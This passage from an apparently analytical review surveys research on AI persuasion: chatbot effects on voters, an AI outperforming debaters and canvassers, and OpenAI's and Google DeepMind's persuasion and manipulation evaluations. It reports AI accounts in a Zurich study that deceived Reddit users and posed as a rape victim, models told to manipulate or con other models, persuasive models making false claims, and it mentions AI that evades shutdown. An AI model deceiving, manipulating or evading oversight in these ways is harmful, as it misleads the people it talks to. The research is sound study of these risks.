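| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots with the standard instructions. Telling a chatbot to avoid facts and evidence cut the gap by more than half in both countries. The effects were largest for a local vote in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people there without a strong opinion, those who talked to the "yes" chatbot ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to the "no" chatbot.

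A campaign would run only one of the two chatbots, so it could expect less than the full gap. The gap is also an average, and the effect varied between voters. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris. But someone who moves from 100 to 96 on this scale will still vote for Trump, so stated votes are more informative. After the conversations, the share of Americans who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada it rose by 5.0 points for Mark Carney, and by 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre when the chatbot could use facts.

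Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. The researchers report that about a third of the effect remained, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change. Because this is a correlation across people, someone whose view was already drifting for other reasons would also count as persuaded. A more direct comparison, between the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up, shows that about a quarter of the effect remained. That is roughly 0.75 points out of 100, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The share who said they would vote for Harris was still 3.0 points higher in the pro-Harris group, but the share for Trump was no higher in the pro-Trump group.

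The effects on policy views seem to have lasted better. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, which compared randomly assigned groups, more than half of the chatbot's immediate effect remained after five weeks.

Lin and colleagues told the American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, which no campaign could honestly say about its own chatbot. This description may have made the chatbots more convincing. In an experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. Disclosing that the chatbot is an AI may weaken persuasion less, since it made no difference in Chen and colleagues' study.

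### Comparing the surveys with real campaigns

David Rand, a senior author of the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that the American effect was "substantially bigger" than a traditional campaign ad would produce. Polskie Radio reports that the effect was about four times as large as the effects of video ads in experiments from the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chen, Kalla and Le object that this comparison is indirect, because the ad experiments used different participants in different settings.

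Ads have an even smaller effect in field trials. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They cite a review of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. Kalla also co-wrote the chatbot cost and benchmarking papers. The review's title calls the persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections "minimal".

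A shift of one or two points in stated votes can't be fairly compared with the smaller effects that campaigns achieve. The chatbot figure is an immediate effect on people who all had the conversation, while a field trial measures later behaviour or opinions among people who could ignore the campaign. A fair comparison would average the effect of Lin and colleagues' chatbots across everyone a campaign approached. In the ordinary Meta campaign, only 0.38% of the accounts reached led to a conversation. Even an effect of 20 points on those people, as large as the immediate effect on immigration, would move the whole audience by less than 0.1 points.

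One of the paper's reviewers raised a similar concern in the journal's *Peer Review File*, that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to persuasion. The reviewer also noted that the study had not measured real behaviour such as turnout or donations.

Turnout is easier to measure than vote choice, because American public records show who voted. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* describes a field trial that the organisation ran and analysed itself, using letters written by volunteers. One kind of letter raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points in a group where 33% would otherwise have voted. Another raised it by 0.1 points, too little to interpret, in a group where 69% would otherwise have voted. Because people wrote the letters, the trial shows only the size of effect that an AI campaign might hope for.

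Chatbots may be more useful for getting supporters to act than for converting opponents. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot raised real signatures by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while changes in attitude came mainly from people who did not. But signing a petition at the end of a paid survey takes much less effort than voting. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that gave voters information and found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or which way they voted.

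### AI texting in 2026

Campaigns have begun to use chatbots without waiting for better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and an AI can answer the replies. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a group that sent AI messages supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor to more than 1.1 million undecided voters. More than 10,000 people, or about 0.9%, replied. Taylor won easily, but the report mentions no control group, so the result doesn't show whether the messages helped.

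Other companies report similar figures. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sells AI texting, told NPR in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. He also said that 5–10% of recipients reply, and that 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. The figures are compatible if the firm counts only longer exchanges as conversations. They come from a company selling the product, and a reply may be a complaint or a request to stop.

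Some voters find chatbots on their own, so reaching them requires no advertising. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude to learn about elections. A campaign doesn't control what those chatbots say, so its cost per persuaded voter doesn't change. But the developer of a popular model, or someone who gained control of it, would have an audience that Chen and colleagues' cost estimate leaves out.

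A limited search of work published up to July 2026 found no randomised field trial of AI-written political messages. On the Wisconsin figures, a trial that simply compared everyone who got a text with everyone who didn't would need far too many voters. If the chatbot shifted the votes of those who replied by five percentage points, the average effect across all 1.1 million recipients would be about 0.05 points. Detecting this reliably would take around 19 million voters in each group, even if the researchers could see every ballot.

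A campaign could instead randomise people after they reply, giving half a persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only explains how to vote. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, it would need about 1,600 people in each group to answer a survey some weeks later. The Wisconsin campaign had enough replies for such a trial if a third of the people who replied had also answered the survey. Multiplying the measured effect by the reply rate would give an estimate that covers both of Zaller's steps, using the same group of real voters.

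## AI against expert human persuaders

A test of superhuman persuasion has to compare chatbots with skilled people, who can answer back, unlike a campaign ad. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The strongest evidence that AI can persuade at a superhuman level is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with people who had a record of persuading others, including debating champions and professional fundraisers. Their four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. All of these people had signed up for paid research, so the results are only indirect evidence of how AI would persuade in the field.

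### The human opponents

The first three experiments measured political views. Each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either a person or an AI persuader without learning which, and then rated the position again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the effects below are differences from that group.

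Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of human persuader. Some were ordinary members of Prolific, the survey website. Others were the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public during their careers.

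| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on views, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific members | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
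| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid research and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The four best persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and tournament performers also earned a bonus for each conversation, typically £8 to £10, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to AI.

None of AI's leads is likely to be chance, since even the smallest has a 95% interval of 2.5 to 5.7 points. The first four leads compare people with AI's average across all three experiments, while the coached debaters are compared only with the AI in their own experiment. By that second measure, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. Among participants who initially disagreed with the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

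During two four-hour coaching sessions, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they became only about one point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

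The evidence about groups is firmer than the evidence about individuals. After a statistical adjustment for luck, the best persuader was a coached debater who still scored four points below AI. But each debater held only about 18 conversations before coaching and 25 after it, and the adjustment pulls uncertain scores towards the group average, so a rare talent would be hard to spot. Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI, assuming that talent is normally distributed with the narrow spread they estimated. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 individual estimates were significantly above AI's. If everyone were exactly as good as AI, about 16 would have been by chance, so there is no sign of a hidden group of people who can beat it.

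The format probably held the humans back. Canvassers and debaters usually speak, but here they had to type. To keep out AI-written answers, the website stopped them from pasting in prepared text. It also stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a folder of ready answers would be faster. But Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that published experiments lag behind AI development, so newer models may have a larger lead.

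### More information, faster

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would take almost nine minutes.

To test how much message length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that sent shorter, slower messages alongside the coached debaters. Its messages averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. The AI's 4.1-point lead fell to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the website randomly assigned participants to the two versions of the AI, the restriction itself must have caused the loss of persuasiveness. The experiment changed length and speed together, though, so it can't show which mattered more.

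The slowed AI may still have had a small advantage, because its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges to the coached debaters' 4.7, so it wrote about a quarter more words in total. Even so, it only tied with them. On this evidence, AI's arguments are no more persuasive, word for word, than a well-prepared debater's.

The researchers think AI wins because it makes more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, compared with about 7 points for how well it understood them.

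But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The published figures imply that coached debaters made about five checkable claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive, or something else they wrote must have made up the difference. Nobody randomised the number of claims, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other things a longer message has room for, such as more examples, answers to objections and courtesy.

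Human persuaders would probably not have closed the gap by changing their style. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening instead of facts. AI's lead over these conversations was 6.0 points, and they were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

### What makes a model more persuasive

All of these AI persuaders had instructions to provide information, a strategy from an earlier, larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three survey experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant.

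| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained on past shifts in opinion, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

For comparison, the commercial models had an average effect of 9.8 points before the special training. Personal information added the least, no more than a point by any method. This fits the later finding that AI's advantage comes from volume, though it may surprise readers who expect AI to persuade by finding each person's weak spot. Model size mattered less than it first appears, because it was not reliably related to persuasiveness among models that companies had trained with their own methods.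 Two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points.

The training method resembles Meta's for its ad writer. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the participant's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Training a chatbot to imitate the most persuasive past conversations produced no detectable gain, so training on measured effects again worked better than training on examples. Neither team tested a reward model trained on raters' opinions, which is the comparison most relevant to panels.

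The *Science* study also compared conversations with fixed text. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 41% more. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. AI outperformed the experts in conversation, which is little evidence of whether it would write a better leaflet.

The researchers used other AI models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims, and found that the instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when it was told to deliver facts instead of using tactics such as storytelling. When a model has to produce many facts, it seems to run out of true ones, or at least to produce claims carelessly.

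The false claims were probably a by-product of this pressure and not the reason people changed their minds. In the experiments with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also failed to notice the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Neither study randomised accuracy, so it is unclear whether a model limited to true claims would persuade less, perhaps because it would have fewer claims to make. Some models in the later experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

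### Donations to Save the Children

Persuading people about a policy does not necessarily lead them to act. When Hackenburg and other colleagues had chatbots promote petitions, telling the chatbots to use facts greatly increased support but made no visible difference to the number of signatures. For the fourth experiment with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured donations and gave the AI different instructions.

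The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers took part, for £140 an hour and the chance of a prize. They competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to explain concretely what an individual donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in the petition research.

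The 2,888 participants came from Prolific. Of these, 1,528 talked to Claude, 1,019 talked to a canvasser, and 341 had a neutral conversation. The typical persuasive conversation lasted ten minutes. Each participant then received a £1 bonus and could keep it or give any part of it to the charity.

| Comparison | Difference in average donation, in pence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, compared with a neutral conversation | +21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
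| Canvassers, compared with a neutral conversation | +6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI, compared with canvassers | +14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

AI clearly raised more than the canvassers. The share of participants who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average, so larger gifts account for most of the lead. According to the paper's summary, AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is much less certain than the lead, because the canvassers' effect was small and imprecisely estimated. The published intervals are compatible with any ratio from about 2 to 11. The ratio also compares gains over a neutral conversation, so it does not mean that AI collected three times as much money.

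This experiment falls between a survey experiment and a field trial. The behaviour was real because participants gave up money they could have kept, so donating just to please the researchers would have cost them money. But they had come to the website to take part in studies, and a stranger had just given them the pound. Linch objects that the result overstates AI's ability because decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary giving. AppcoUK's real donors gave about £36.50 on average. In the experiment, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23 and raised 7 pence more than small talk, so the canvassers were clearly not doing their usual job. They could not use their voices or faces, or pick out people in a crowd who looked willing to stop.

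Participants also rated their partners on 14 statements about how the conversation had influenced them, and AI scored higher on all 14. A charity that chose its fundraiser by these ratings would have chosen correctly. The ratings were less useful for explaining why AI was more persuasive. Claude's instructions concerned the impact of a donation, but its largest leads were for helping people plan to give and building up their commitment step by step. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that people who felt convinced gave high marks for everything.

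### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again. In the political experiments, 2,782 people rated the same positions, typically ten months after their conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could easily be chance. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than theirs.

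An effect that lasts ten months after one conversation is unusual and hard to attribute to mere politeness from participants. However, the effect is small, and the researchers did not preregister the follow-up. The *Science* study found that only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the loss may happen in that month, although the two studies used different models and participants.

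The donation effect was not clearly detectable about four and a half months later, when participants received another pound and the same choice. Those who had talked to AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, but the interval, −2.2 to 5.0, includes zero. A charity that depends on monthly gifts would care more about this result than the first one.

### The dispute over real-world influence

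Superhuman persuasion means reliably exceeding the best human persuaders under stated conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested in single text conversations between strangers, about policy or a small donation, with someone paid to take part. It is less clear that these groups included the best human persuaders, because competitive debaters train to convince judges, and the researchers acknowledge that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better. The experiments did not test persuasion in person or by someone the listener already trusts, such as a friend or doctor, and they did not measure votes or large donations.

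Some of the disagreement about whether AI is "superhuman" at persuasion comes from how broadly people define persuasion. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, includes attracting attention, building relationships and deceiving people. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between an average person and an average professional. Linch accepts the experimental results but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world.

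Ben Tappin and Felix Simon have argued the point about attention most strongly. Tappin, who argued in 2025 that exposure matters more than persuasiveness, co-authored both the *Science* study and the experiments with experts, so the argument comes partly from the people who ran the experiments. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports the *Science* team's warning that sustained engagement with dense arguments may be very hard to achieve outside a study. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Few people will spend ten minutes talking politics with a chatbot unless somebody pays them, as Chen and colleagues found when they advertised one on Facebook.

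Simon and Altay (2025) made a similar case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, which reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more. The review is good evidence against those predictions, but weaker evidence about the models in these experiments, because most of those models did not exist in 2024.

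The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a more recent test. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of it, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. When one campaign used AI to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world.

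The low reply rate supports Simon's argument, but the election results add little to it. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the spending went on ads, which don't allow the kind of conversation in which AI beat the debaters. An effective texting campaign wouldn't have shown up in the results either, because so few of the voters it contacted replied. Some campaigns weren't trying to persuade voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the technology as a way to hear from more voters and only sometimes to change their minds.

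In one case, AI persuaded people whom nobody had recruited. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly had AI accounts argue on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts did better than about 98% of the human users. They also lied, and one posed as a rape victim. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. The users had not agreed to talk to an AI, but they had asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

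The AI doesn't have to draw people into a conversation when they consult chatbots by choice, and this is the best reply to Tappin and Simon. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms*, writes that millions of people use chatbots to look up election information. Hackenburg and colleagues put the number who talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, about any subject, in the hundreds of millions. If one American in ten uses a chatbot to learn about an election, as the lowest survey estimate cited earlier suggests, that is about 26 times the share that Chen and colleagues' ads drew into a conversation.

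These users differ from the participants. Someone who asks when the polls close does not spend 14 minutes on a policy that somebody else picked. The chatbot is also usually not instructed to push one side, whereas every AI persuader in the experiments was. A developer could add such an instruction, and a small shift repeated over many conversations might last longer than the effect of a single one, but nobody has tested this yet. The experiments with experts tested one conversation per issue, and any repeats across studies were incidental. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

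## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tested for dangerous persuasion

AI developers have to judge whether a model is safe before the public uses it, so they cannot wait for field results. Instead, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause a particular kind of serious harm. OpenAI tested for dangerous persuasion mainly with raters' opinions and simulated conversations, and in April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the risks that can hold up a release. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of risks five months later and tested a model on more than 10,000 people. None of these tests included a field trial, so they are only indirect evidence of what a persuasive model would do once released.

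### The ChangeMyView score

OpenAI (2024) described its persuasion tests in the system card, or safety report, for its o1 model. The main test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human-written replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters read a post with one reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

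OpenAI used 3,000 of these ratings to estimate the chance that a random AI reply would score higher than a random human one, and called the result a percentile. The figure was roughly 80% to 90% for o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI set the threshold for "clear superhuman performance" at 95% and rated o1's persuasion risk as medium, the second of four levels. Under its rules at the time, it could not release a model that still rated high, the third level, after safety training. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test for o3-mini in January 2025 and found the same range.

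Normally, a reply at the 95th percentile beats 95% of human replies. OpenAI's percentile is the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply beats a randomly chosen human one, so it also depends on how much the AI replies vary in quality. If the scores of both kinds of reply follow normal distributions with equal spread, an 80% chance of winning puts the average AI reply above about 88% of human replies, and a 90% chance puts it above about 97%. A typical reply from o1 could therefore have outscored 95% of the human replies while o1 stayed below OpenAI's threshold.

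The five-point scale also makes that threshold hard to cross. Suppose 7% of human replies get a 5, 24% a 4, 38% a 3, 24% a 2 and 7% a 1. A model that got a 5 for 80% of its replies and a 4 for the rest would win only about 93% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. OpenAI chose human replies it considered persuasive, so its models probably faced better competition than the forum's average.

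Chen and colleagues object that the test measures perceived effectiveness. The forum's deltas record whether the person who held an opinion gave it up, but OpenAI's raters had not written the posts and had no opinion at stake. Chen and colleagues argue that such tests could greatly overstate or understate a model's persuasiveness because ratings predict measured effects so poorly. They also point out that testing single messages may underestimate models that can hold a conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues later confirmed.

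The research on ratings doesn't show that OpenAI ranked AI and human writers in the wrong order. Most of it concerns choices between two similar messages, and comparing the averages of two large groups of texts may be easier. In the donation experiment, participants' ratings correctly favoured AI over the canvassers. The bigger problem is that nobody can tell from OpenAI's score how much the texts change readers' views. A 90% chance of a higher rating could go with a large effect or none.

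A developer can avoid this problem by asking readers about their own views. Chen and colleagues note that Anthropic did this in 2024 by measuring people's support for a claim before and after they read an argument. They criticise the study on other grounds, including that repeat participants were much more common among those who read human-written arguments.

### Three further tests, with different results

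OpenAI's other persuasion tests used raters or a second AI model. In one, raters saw two short political messages written by different models and picked the more persuasive one. In another, GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100, and the tested model played a con artist trying to get some of it. In the last, the tested model had to trick GPT-4o into saying a codeword without arousing suspicion. Where OpenAI reported results both with and without safety training, the table gives the results without it.

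| Test | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to ChangeMyView posts | 80–90% chance of outscoring a human reply | 80–90% |
| Political messages, against GPT-4o | Won 47.1% | Lost overall |
| Getting money from GPT-4o | Paid in 24% of conversations, 5% of all the money | Paid in 79%, 9% of all the money |
| Making GPT-4o say a codeword | About 20% better than GPT-4o | Succeeded in 73% |

The tests rank the models differently. On ChangeMyView, o1 and o3-mini look equally persuasive, but o3-mini got money from GPT-4o more than three times as often as o1 did. Even that advantage depends on the measure, because o3-mini received about $11 per payment and o1 about $21. In the political comparison, OpenAI reported that o1 won 47.1% of the time against GPT-4o in December and 53.3% in January. The reversal could reflect chance or changes in the versions OpenAI compared.

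The simulated games are easy to repeat, and running 1,000 conversations per model reduces the effect of chance on the results. But GPT-4o has no savings of its own to lose, and it was instructed to use the money rationally. A model may learn to exploit GPT-4o's weaknesses without learning how to exploit people's.

### The undisclosed experiment on the same forum

The closest field counterpart to OpenAI's main test is the University of Zurich experiment described earlier, in which researchers secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView. The posters themselves decided whether a reply had changed their minds, and the AI's replies competed with everyone else's.

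The AI accounts reportedly outperformed about 98% of human users, but this doesn't show that they crossed OpenAI's 95% line, because the figure comes from ranking accounts instead of comparing single replies. If most users change the poster's mind with between 1% and 5% of their replies, an account that succeeded with 10% would outrank nearly all of them and still fail nine times out of ten. The researchers also decided not to publish the results after the backlash, so the figure deserves more caution than one from a published study.

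Nobody asked the posters for their consent to the research. The accounts used invented identities, such as that of a rape victim, which deceived people about painful subjects. These identities also make the result hard to interpret, because a survivor's apparent experience, rather than the argument, may have persuaded a poster. Replies disclosed as AI-written might have persuaded fewer people.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

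In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, the capabilities it measures before each major release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A tracked capability must meet five criteria. It must have a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Tests must be able to measure something that closely corresponds to the harm. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

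OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but does not go through them one by one. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards for recording where content came from. The company planned to address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

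Fortune (2025) reported that the revised policy split AI safety experts, several of whom praised its clearer risk categories. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that some aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He objects that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a research category, its term for a risk that it studies but that does not yet meet the criteria. The old policy's highest threshold, which Mowshowitz quotes, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which could plainly cause severe harm.

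Current models are far from that threshold. Even the AI that beat expert debaters moved people by about 13 points out of 100, and most of that effect had faded ten months later. Their current weakness is still not a good reason to stop measuring persuasion. In the same document, OpenAI writes that its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, but it continued to track both.

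Measurability is a better defence for OpenAI, since its own persuasion tests did not closely track any harm. But a risk that is hard to measure seems a natural candidate for OpenAI's research list, which has five other subjects, including AI systems that copy themselves and evade shutdown.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists no persuasion test in its contents, but it does include a test of emotional reliance, in which simulated users try to draw the model into an unhealthy attachment. In that test, 98.1% of GPT-5.5's replies followed OpenAI's policy. The company also estimated how often the model would deceive users in typical ChatGPT conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on the same three tracked categories. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's September flagship, again includes tests of emotional reliance and deception, including whether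 the model discloses that a search tool is broken.

These tests mostly measure how a model tends to behave with an ordinary user, whereas the ChangeMyView test measured how well it could argue when told to. A model could pass all of these tests and still be very persuasive when a campaign or a fraudster uses it.

OpenAI's misuse investigations do cover fraudsters, and they show how scammers reach people, which the earlier tests did not. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who found American doctors in their forties by replying to their social media posts about golf. Other scammers used text messages, fake job offers or advertisements. The scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and fluent. But the investigations have no control group, so they cannot show whether the AI's wording persuaded more victims than the scammers' own would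 have. They also cover only the misuse that OpenAI detects.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Its researchers then published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tests the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants from the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which gives people evidence to weigh for themselves.

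The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to state their view on a policy, on how to divide money between a safe and a risky fund, or on two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction. The researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics on half of those participants, and to avoid deceiving the other half or inventing facts.

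Everyone then gave a final view and made two decisions. The first was whether to make a commitment that involved no money, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second was how to use a bonus for taking part. Participants could donate some of it to a campaign group, invest it in the strategy they had chosen, or give it up for a trial of a supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants did not learn this until the end, so they chose as if real money were at stake.

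| Outcome, compared with the cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | More often with AI | More often with AI, most of all with manipulative instructions | Less often with AI that had no manipulative instructions |
| Switched sides | More often with AI | More often with AI | More often only with manipulative instructions |
| Commitment without payment | More often with AI | No clear difference | No clear difference |
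| Commitment of bonus money | No clear difference | More often with AI | No clear difference |

Gemini therefore changed both views and behaviour, but it had a clear effect on what people did with money only in finance. The study could have missed effects in the other domains, because each domain had only about 1,100 people per group. If 30% of those who read the cards took some step, AI would have needed to raise that share by about five percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by more after correcting for the number of comparisons.

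The outcomes are counts of people, so they don't show how far each person moved. Someone who went from 49 to 51 had switched sides, even though someone who moved much further, from 10 to 45, had not. This makes it hard to compare Gemini with the AI persuaders in other studies, where researchers measured effects in points.

The petition result also partly repeats the result for views. Participants saw a petition that matched their final view, and only signatures for Gemini's side counted as success. Suppose 50% of people who read the cards and 60% of those who talked to Gemini end up on that side, and 40% of people sign whichever petition they see. The share signing for Gemini's side would rise from 20% to 24% without anyone becoming more willing to sign. That increase would follow from the change in views, so it would not be separate evidence that the conversation moved people to act.

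In finance, investing the bonus was not clearly against participants' interests. The investment could double, keep its value or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, the average gain would be about 17%, so a participant who understood the offer better might sensibly have invested more. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to Gemini helped people engage with the technical details. That would be a benefit, even though the test counts the result as successful influence.

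### Manipulative tactics and their results

The researchers also counted eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They hoped the counts would predict whether people changed their minds, which would let a developer screen a new model by reading its replies instead of recruiting thousands of people. The team compared an LLM judge's verdicts with human judgements, then used the judge to count tactics in the public policy conversations only.

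With manipulative instructions, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Yet in public policy, the effects of the two versions did not clearly differ. Because participants received one version or the other at random, this is good evidence that more manipulation does not automatically bring more success. However, the instructions may also have changed other things. If threats and guilt replaced facts that the other version included, a harmful tactic could work and still bring no overall gain.

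People were less likely to change their views in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it attacked another group or encouraged distrust of their surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring people's responses. These correlations do not show what each tactic causes, since Gemini may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting.

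Gemini also used these tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. That is another reason to be cautious about tests such as OpenAI's con-artist game, in which an AI plays the victim.

### Different domains and countries

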